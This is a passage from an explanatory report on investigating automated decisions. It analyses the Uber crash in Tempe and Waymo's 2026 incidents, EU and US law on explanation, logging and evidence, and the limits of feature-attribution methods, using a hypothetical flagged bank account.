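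Those positions would have helped predict Herzberg's path. According to the NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left lane at 3.9 seconds. Based on the lane widths, the left lane began about 20 feet from the median, so she had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second. At that pace, she would be about 43 feet from the median when the SUV arrived, which was inside the SUV's lane (33 to 47 feet). The positions are approximate, and an error of a foot or two could move the estimate out of the lane. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane rather than across it.

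The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB's factual account attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but the design it describes doesn't support that explanation. A crosswalk affected which goal the software assigned to a pedestrian, and the NTSB describes no rule by which it affected whether the software classified someone as a pedestrian. The later analysis treats the misclassification as a separate limitation, and the cause therefore remains unexplained.

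### What the logs leave open

Uber supplied the data on classifications and predicted paths. The NTSB group that examined the software had three listed members, one each from the NTSB, Uber and Volvo. Volvo's recorders in the SUV also stored its speed and movements, and the investigators found that these matched Uber's data. But the Volvo recorders did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so that part of the timeline comes only from Uber's records.

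A recording can also mislead. In the front camera's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that they could see much further than the video suggests. Polk, the attorney of a nearby county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. She also concluded that the video probably didn't show events accurately, and asked for an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen (Polk, 2019).

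The NTSB found that Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip, but the camera couldn't record the phone in use. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her note unusual events, but its log shows that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

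The records establish where the safety driver was looking and what was streaming, but her watching the show is a plausible inference. Whether she was watching it doesn't affect whether she could have seen Herzberg, but it could affect how much blame falls on her employer.

### Three braking rules that worked together

Uber's design also limited how the software could brake. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software waited for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the danger or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the software braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an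 alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to soften an impact and raised the second limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows what these changes could have done from 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 73 feet from Herzberg. It assumes that the brakes respond immediately and that Vasquez does nothing.

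| Change to the braking rules | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| none | 39 mph |
| any one of the three changes | about 39 mph |
| no delay, and braking to soften an impact | 30–35 mph |
| all three changes | 21–24 mph |

Removing only the delay doesn't help, because the software still wouldn't brake hard for a collision it couldn't avoid. Allowing it to brake to soften the impact doesn't help either if it waits until the last fifth of a second. As with the two fatal injuries, an investigator who tested one rule at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they account for at least 15 mph.

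### Would someone or something else have stopped in time?

The logs can only provide a starting point for working out whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, because they record what actually happened. The SUV left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision. The NTSB calculated that a driver who began to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time.

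This figure seems too strict. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the SUV needed to stop from the time left before impact. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. At 44 mph, with the braking force police measured on that road, the SUV would have stopped in about 70 feet, so the driver had roughly 2.6 seconds to begin braking.

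It is harder to establish when a driver would have noticed Herzberg. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew someone would be there. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time to react fairly reflects this evidence.

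The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated what its system would have done for 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The SUV missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

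Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The result depends on the second assumption because the simulated SUV avoided her by arriving late enough for her to walk clear. Video of the crash shows her looking towards the SUV about a second before impact, and a person who sees a car coming may stop. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested a real Volvo of the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. This supports Volvo's claim without relying on perfect sensors, but the dummy, like the simulated pedestrian, didn't react to the car.

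### Uber's simulation of its revised software

Uber tested the September 2018 version of its software on the circumstances of the crash. According to the NTSB, this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the road, began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and its predictions could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It also included the new braking rules and, according to the NTSB document on the software, unlisted "other changes". If Uber's account of the simulation is right, the new version as a whole would have avoided the crash, but the simulation doesn't show which change was responsible.

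The braking rules can't have changed the outcome in this simulation, because the software began to brake long before there was an emergency. Keeping the earlier positions may not have mattered either. If the software recognises Herzberg at once and doesn't reclassify her, even the old design keeps her positions and might have predicted her path from them. The decisive improvement may therefore be in recognition, which the NTSB gives the least information about.

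Separating just two of the changes would require four runs, of which the published findings cover two:

| | Earlier positions discarded | Earlier positions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old recognition | collision (the crash itself) | not reported |
| New recognition | not reported | no collision (Uber's simulation) |

If the SUV avoided Herzberg in both missing runs, either change would have been enough. If it hit her in both, both changes would have been necessary. If it avoided her in only one, the change made in that run would be the one that mattered. Five changes would give 32 combinations. A company could run all of them in a simulator, but someone has to ask for them, and outsiders can't run them without the software.

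This gap matters for assigning responsibility because a court might judge discarding an object's history very differently from having an unreliable classifier. Discarding the history was a design choice that someone at Uber could have reviewed before the crash, while an unreliable classifier is a known weakness of experimental systems.

### Probable cause and criminal responsibility

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software, because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's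 weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB doesn't mention the software's design in its probable cause, but criticises it in separate findings. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators often met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters, so it expected them, but its software had no goal for them. About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

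Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In March 2019, Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation from 28 July 2023 (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). 12News reported that her lawyer argued at the hearing that the state, Uber and Herzberg were also responsible. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

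Because of the plea and the settlement, neither case went to a trial where experts could have challenged the logs or Uber's simulation. Even in a civil trial, the NTSB's reports couldn't have been used as evidence, because federal law bars them from lawsuits for damages arising from the accident. Its investigations also don't assign fault. The criminal outcomes don't show that Uber's contribution was small. If an attentive operator, active Volvo brakes or better recognition would each have prevented the death, the lack of each was a but-for cause. Choosing among these causes requires a judgement about each party's duties.

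### What an explainer could have added

The written design explains why the history was lost, but not why the classifications changed. An explainer might have helped with the classifications. An analyst could remove the bicycle from the lidar data, fill in the background and rerun the classifier. If it then recognised a pedestrian, the bicycle was a cause of the classifier's error. The analyst could also add a crosswalk to the software's map, leaving the sensor data unchanged, to check whether the missing crosswalk affected recognition.

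An explainer that deletes or masks inputs could have missed the main problem with the predicted path. It can attribute the prediction only to inputs that the predictor received, and the software had already discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. The analyst would have to restore those positions and see whether the prediction changed. An analyst who had read the design would know to try this, but might not with only a list of attributions.

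Both kinds of test require a replay. The NTSB describes only a playback of the recorded sensor data and the SUV's movements, which Uber provided at the agency's request. A playback can't show what the software would have done with a different input.

To replay the decision, an investigator would need the raw lidar, radar and camera data, the map, and the exact software, including any learned weights. A version number isn't enough to identify the software. The supporting document gives the version as 2018.071.3p1, while the final report prints the last character as the letter l. A digital fingerprint computed from the files would prevent such confusion and reveal any later changes to them.

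Each prediction depended on which earlier positions the software still held, so a replay must either load a saved state or start before the radar first detected Herzberg. If any component uses random numbers, the investigator also needs the seeds.

Timing matters too, because the software gave priority to more recent observations when it combined data from its sensors. If one scan reached the classifier slightly later in the replay than it had in the SUV, the classification could change. At Tempe, a communication delay also left it unclear whether the planned slowdown had started before Vasquez took the wheel.

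Before altering the input, the investigator should run the original and check that the software reproduces the logged classifications at the logged times. If it doesn't, the reconstruction is incomplete, and the results of any later deletion are unreliable. A newer version of the software can't replace the one involved in the crash, since even equally accurate trajectory predictors can rely on different road users.

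### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" and the assistant answered "No". The car then passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

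The human contribution is much clearer in Austin than at Tempe, where investigators had to infer from a camera what Vasquez was doing. The Austin records show the question, the answer and the movement that followed. But the order of events alone doesn't prove that the answer caused the car to move. To test that, Waymo could rerun the software with the answer changed to "Yes". It could also rerun it with no answer, to see whether the software would have waited. Neither test would explain why the software needed help to recognise the signals.

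The Austin case also shows how hard it is to judge a software change from later incidents. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to address the problem, and a spokesperson told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that performance had improved materially. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the cars may have met more school buses, or people may have reported more incidents once they knew about the problem. Replaying the earlier encounters with the old and new software would be a better test.

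The NTSB is also investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school, causing minor injuries. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that Waymo said its car had slowed from 17 to 6 mph before contact, and that a peer-reviewed model showed an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo uses the imagined attentive driver in its own defence, whereas at Tempe the comparison counted against the operator. Waymo's comparison is with a human driver "in this same situation". If that situation includes the speed of 17 mph, the comparison leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. The NTSB had not finished either investigation by March 2026, and it expected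 the one in Austin to take 12 to 14 months.

### What the vehicles have to record

Investigators can replay a decision only if someone kept the records. In 2019 the NTSB noted that NHTSA had set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems. NHTSA's voluntary guidance covered 12 subjects, including data recording.

NHTSA has since required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order 2021-01. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a narrative that Waymo filed under this order in 2026. A car hit a stationary Waymo vehicle from behind at a red light in Atlanta, and a passenger alleged moderate injuries. Waymo states that the automated system was engaged, but the narrative contains no sensor data and the street names are blacked out, so a regulator could learn of the crash from it but could not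 replay it.

Recording rules cover different parts of the data needed for a replay. The US federal rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, covers measurements such as speed and braking in cars that have a recorder, but doesn't require manufacturers to install one. UN Regulation No. 157, for cars that keep themselves in lane, requires a record of events such as the system being switched on or off and requests for the driver to take over. At Tempe, such a record would have shown that the software was in control until 0.02 seconds before impact, but not how it classified Herzberg.

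California's Vehicle Code goes further, requiring in section 38750 that autonomous vehicles in public operation have a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. The company must keep the data for three years. Such a record would have covered the whole encounter at Tempe, including the classifier's input. An investigator would still need the original software, its internal state and the timing of its messages to find out why the classifier identified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

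## Courts and regulators: the right to an explanation and the disclosure of evidence

A company that has kept all the records of a disputed decision may still refuse to show them to the person affected. European law gives people some rights to an explanation and to evidence, and US courts have tests for what an expert may tell a jury. None of these rules requires a particular method of explanation.

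The main European judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this response broke the law, but the company disclosed nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

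The information CK received also showed that she had very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. A second court in Vienna therefore asked whether she had to be able to check that an explanation was true. Its expert thought she needed her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

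### What the Court required

The Court of Justice of the EU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, however complex the calculation. A formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is a causal claim about the model. The Court permits it but doesn't require it, and doesn't specify which changes the company must try or how many it must report. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU likewise says only that such information "could" be appropriate.

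The words "actually applied" exclude some explanations, such as DyGNNExplainer's explanation of a label that DyGNNExplainer got right but the bank's model got wrong. If the Vienna court finds that the real assessment differed from the one based on equal weights, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and its answer gives CK no express right to the material she would need to test the explanation. She can check whether her personal data are correct, but this wouldn't show whether the company used them as it claims.

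A company that considers the information a trade secret, or finds other people's data in it, must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Austrian rule that normally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at risk is incompatible with the GDPR. An authority can therefore examine material that the customer never sees, although the judgment doesn't require the authority to rerun the model.

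A later ruling lets a company reject a request for personal data made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR (case C-526/24, March 2026), according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. Someone who wants the data to contest a refusal has a different purpose, and should probably state it in the request.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

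The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern systems classified as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. For other systems, it doesn't expressly require logs to include the full input, the trained weights or the random seeds, so a company could comply and still be unable to replay a decision.

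Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives individuals the right to ask whoever used a system to explain its role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

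Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation of a decision's "main elements" may not do that if it omits what would have changed the result.

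The table shows how the two articles treat some of the systems discussed so far.

| System | Logs under Article 12 | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| credit scoring of individuals | yes | yes |
| detection of financial fraud | no, exempt from the credit-scoring entry | no |
| safety component in managing road traffic | yes | no, expressly excluded |
| ECG software that needs outside approval as a medical device | yes | no, not in Annex III |
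| driving software in a car | no | no |

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the high-risk requirements. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under the product laws in Annex I. According to the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. For medical devices and similar products, the Commission can limit Article 12 where product law already protects people equally well.

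The amendments leave the wording of Article 86 unchanged, and it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* notes. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, these provisions mean that a person refused credit today by an existing scoring system can't yet rely on Article 86. A court might read them differently, because the legislators postponed Article 12 but not Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

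Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, along with aircraft and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to these products, and Articles 12 and 86 are not among them. The Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. Those rules could require European cars to log what their driving software perceived, but a person injured by a car can't rely on Article 12 to argue that such a log was required.

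### Evidence in a claim for damage

Someone who wants compensation needs evidence of the harm as well as an explanation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software. It covers products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives 9 December, the date before a correction in May 2026. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

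Suppose a hospital buys ECG software that first comes on the market in 2027. The software classifies the ECG of a patient having a heart attack as normal, the doctors send him home, and he dies. His family must prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

If the family present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Disclosure could give the family's expert the recording and the test results. But the court can't order the manufacturer to disclose a recording that nobody kept, and the directive doesn't expressly oblige a manufacturer to run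 new experiments on its model.

The court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A recital of the directive gives products that lack legally required logging as an example of the second situation. Poor records could therefore help the injured person, even though they make the decision harder to explain.

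Once the family have established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. Death from an untreated infarction is typical of software that fails to detect infarctions. The presumption helps the family because no explainer can show whether a correct classification would have saved the patient. The manufacturer can rebut it, for instance by showing that the infarction was already too severe to treat.

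A further presumption applies if the family still face excessive difficulties in proving their case after the disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity. They then have to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. An explainer could help them show this. If replacing a noisy stretch of the recording with a clean one changed the classification to infarction, the family could argue that the software was unsafe for ordinary hospital recordings. A single missed infarction would be weaker evidence, because the test for a defect is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a classifier to be right every time.

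Other rules in the directive would apply to future crashes in the EU like the one in Tempe. A product isn't defective merely because a better version appears later, so a simulation in which new software avoids the collision wouldn't by itself prove a defect in the old software. The manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when someone else, such as an inattentive safety driver, contributed to the damage, but it may be reduced if the injured person was at fault.

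### What US courts ask of an expert

US federal courts use Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide whether an expert may testify. Under the wording in force since December 2023, the party calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

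The Supreme Court listed ways to judge the reliability of an expert's method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. Some states, including New York, still use the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which depends on general acceptance alone.

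Under *Frye*, an expert's choice of which version of Shapley values to use could be a problem, because researchers still disagree about how to fill in missing inputs. Under *Daubert*, test results can lead the judge to admit a disputed method or exclude a popular one.

*Daubert* also requires the method to fit the question. In the Court's example, knowing the phases of the moon may help to establish whether a night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night. Likewise, an explainer that reliably identifies causes in the model can be useless for establishing causes in the world. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court confirmed that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large.

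Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid its four conditions by submitting a program's output without one. The federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to prevent this. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four conditions if Rule 702 would apply to a witness giving the same evidence. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. Public comments closed on 16 February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and under the ordinary timetable, which includes Supreme Court approval and a period for Congress to object, it could not take effect before December 2027.

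### A restricted account

Suppose Omar sells his motorbike for €900. The buyer pays him on a Friday, the day his salary arrives. On Saturday morning Omar sends €900 to his sister abroad, whom he has never paid before. On Monday his bank restricts the account because a network model has flagged it.

The model starts at 2 points. It adds 5 if the account has received money from an account the bank had already flagged, 4 if money leaves within a day of arriving, and 3 if it goes to a new recipient abroad. The bank had already flagged the buyer, so Omar's score is 14. The model flags every account with 11 or more points.

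| Change to the record | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | yes |
| no payment from the buyer | 9 | no |
| transfer to his sister three days later | 10 | no |
| transfer to someone abroad he had paid before | 11 | yes |

Either of two changes would reverse the flag on its own. From the first, Omar learns that the flag depended on the buyer, so he can send the bank the sales contract. From the second, he learns that the timing of his transfer also mattered, so he can explain that his sister needed the money. Neither change shows that he did anything wrong. They also don't show that he should avoid such payments in future, because the model may change.

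He may have trouble obtaining either answer. Article 86 of the AI Act probably doesn't help him, since Annex III exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. The GDPR right applies if the bank restricted the account automatically. It may also apply if an employee approved the restriction, because the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a score can itself be an automated decision when others draw strongly on it. But the buyer's flag is information about someone else, so the bank might have to submit it to an authority or court before disclosing it. EU anti-money-laundering law also forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them as suspicious, which can limit what the bank may say.

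A regulator learns little from one reversed flag and would want the same test run on many accounts. Suppose deleting one payment from a flagged sender removes the flag on 400 of 1,000 restricted accounts, and 380 of those 400 customers turn out to have acted lawfully. The regulator would then have good reason to question the rule about flagged senders. It would also need to know how many criminals the rule had caught and whether it affected some groups of customers more than others.

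A court would have to separate several claims. The table applies Rule 702 to what an expert might say about Omar's case.

| Expert's statement | Support | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Without the buyer's payment, the model would not have flagged the account. | replay of the original model | The model or the record might not be the original. |
| The buyer's payment accounts for 42% of the score above the starting value. | Shapley values | Another comparison gives another percentage. |
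| Without that payment, the bank would not have restricted the account. | replay and evidence of how staff treat flags | Staff might have acted for another reason. |
| The payment shows that Omar was laundering money. | nothing in the replay | The conclusion doesn't follow from the data. |

The first statement does well under *Daubert* because the other side can repeat the replay and check the score. It would probably also satisfy *Frye*, since rerunning a program on altered data is an ordinary technique. But it doesn't establish that the restriction was unlawful, which depends on the contract, the banking rules and how quickly the bank investigated.

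If the restriction on his account made Omar miss a rent payment and lose his flat, Directive 2024/2853 would not normally help him either. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and losses that follow from these, but not money lost only because an account was restricted.

### When an interested party chooses the explanation

The bank can truthfully tell Omar about either change. It has a reason to mention his hasty transfer and leave out the buyer, because the transfer makes the restriction look like a response to his own conduct, whereas he couldn't have known that the buyer's payment was suspicious.

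*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explainers applied after training can't achieve the transparency that the law is meant to secure when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. The paper calls these situations adversarial and distinguishes them from cooperative ones, such as a developer looking for errors in a model. Most legal disputes are adversarial. The provider typically chooses the explainer, its settings and the data it uses for comparison, and realistic models allow many different explanations of one decision. No accepted standard identifies the correct one, so the recipient can't show that the provider chose badly.

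Omar's score illustrates how much freedom the provider has. Because the model adds up points, the Shapley value for each factor is Omar's points for that factor minus the average in a comparison group, when missing inputs are filled in independently. Suppose 1% of all accounts have received money from a flagged account, 60% send money out within a day, and 10% pay someone new abroad. Among restricted accounts, the figures are 70%, 50% and 20%.

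| Compared with | Buyer's payment | Quick transfer | New recipient abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| an account with none of these | 5.00 (42%) | 4.00 (33%) | 3.00 (25%) |
| the average account | 4.95 (54%) | 1.60 (17%) | 2.70 (29%) |
| the average restricted account | 1.50 (25%) | 2.00 (34%) | 2.40 (41%) |

All three rows are correct. A bank could use the third to draw attention to the sister abroad, and Omar's lawyer could use the second to draw attention to the buyer. The 42% in the expert's statement cannot be interpreted unless the expert also states which comparison it comes from.

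The argument is weaker against a replay, because whether the model would have flagged Omar without the buyer's payment doesn't depend on a comparison group. The bank can still choose which true statement to make, so Omar needs to know about the other changes that would have removed the flag.

### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Attributions can be unreliable even when nobody has an interest in the result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some of the most popular methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a change in its input.

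The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. It is linear if the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Two widely used methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, have both properties.

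An example shows why these properties don't help. Suppose a model's score depends only on how many payments a customer makes abroad each month. The customer makes five, and the comparison group has equal numbers of customers who make zero, four, five and six. Because the model has only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal the customer's score minus the group's average score.

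| Model | 0 payments | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Attribution | Effect of one payment fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | +2 | none |
| B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 8 | +2 | score falls by 2 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 | +2 | score rises by 2 |
| D | 18 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | −2 | score falls by 2 |

The first three models get the same attribution, although one fewer payment has a different effect in each. B and D respond the same way near five payments but get opposite attributions, because they treat customers with no payments differently. The attribution compares the customer with the whole group, but the customer wants to know what a small change would do.

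Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether one payment fewer would lower the score. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when that is correct, and specificity is the chance of answering no when that is correct, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1. In the example, any rule that outputs yes for +2 is right about B but wrong about A and C, and any rule that outputs no for +2 is wrong about B.

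The result depends on several conditions:

- The possible models must be varied enough to differ far from the customer's input while behaving alike near it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The question must concern changes that are small compared with the spread of the comparison group.
- The person must know only the attribution, not the model's other outputs or its form.

Suppose a customer has more payments than average, and the attribution for the number of payments is +2. If everyone knew that the score was a linear function of its inputs, this attribution would show that fewer payments lower the score.

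The theorem is also a worst-case result. It doesn't prove that Shapley values mislead about every model, or that they divide a prediction wrongly. It doesn't apply to the masks of DyGNNExplainer or the deletions that CoDy finds, since these are not attributions with both of the properties it assumes. However, a method isn't reliable just because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the practical question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, one run with four payments would be enough. For Omar, the question is whether a specified change would have removed the flag. The Court of Justice said that this kind of information could be sufficient.

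### Fixed protocols, outside access and repetition

The parties can reduce the provider's freedom by agreeing on a protocol before anyone sees the results. The protocol would specify the model, the record, the permitted changes and any comparison group. It would also require the expert to report every smallest change found. For Omar's account, the bank would have to disclose both reversals. Nobody can try every combination of changes in a long payment history, so the report should also state how many were tried and how they were chosen.

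Following a protocol faithfully doesn't make a bad question useful. For example, if the protocol permitted only changes to the customer's own transfers, the buyer's payment would never appear. The customer's side therefore has to be able to propose changes too.

Giving an independent expert access to the bank's original model addresses the problem more directly. The expert could submit altered histories and receive the scores without seeing the code. This protects much of the trade secret, but many queries could still reveal how to avoid detection, so a court might limit their number and bind the expert to secrecy. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with access to the model can investigate it directly and doesn't need the provider's explanation. That is a good objection to supplied attributions, but it doesn't apply to replaying altered histories, which is a form of direct investigation.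 A company could also deliberately conceal what its model relies on, which is another reason to test the deployed model itself.

A second team should then repeat the test. It needs the technical records for a replay and the original trained model, since equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. If both teams submit the same altered history to a model without random components, they should get the same score. The second team should also run its own search for changes, because repeating the first team's search would miss whatever that search missed.

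Omar could hardly pay two teams of experts over a restricted account. A data protection authority is better placed, because the GDPR lets it obtain from the bank all the information it needs for its work. It could run the same protocol on hundreds of accounts and, as far as the law allows, tell each customer which changes would have removed the flag. But the authority may lack the staff or equipment to run the bank's model, so it may have to supervise the bank as it runs the tests.
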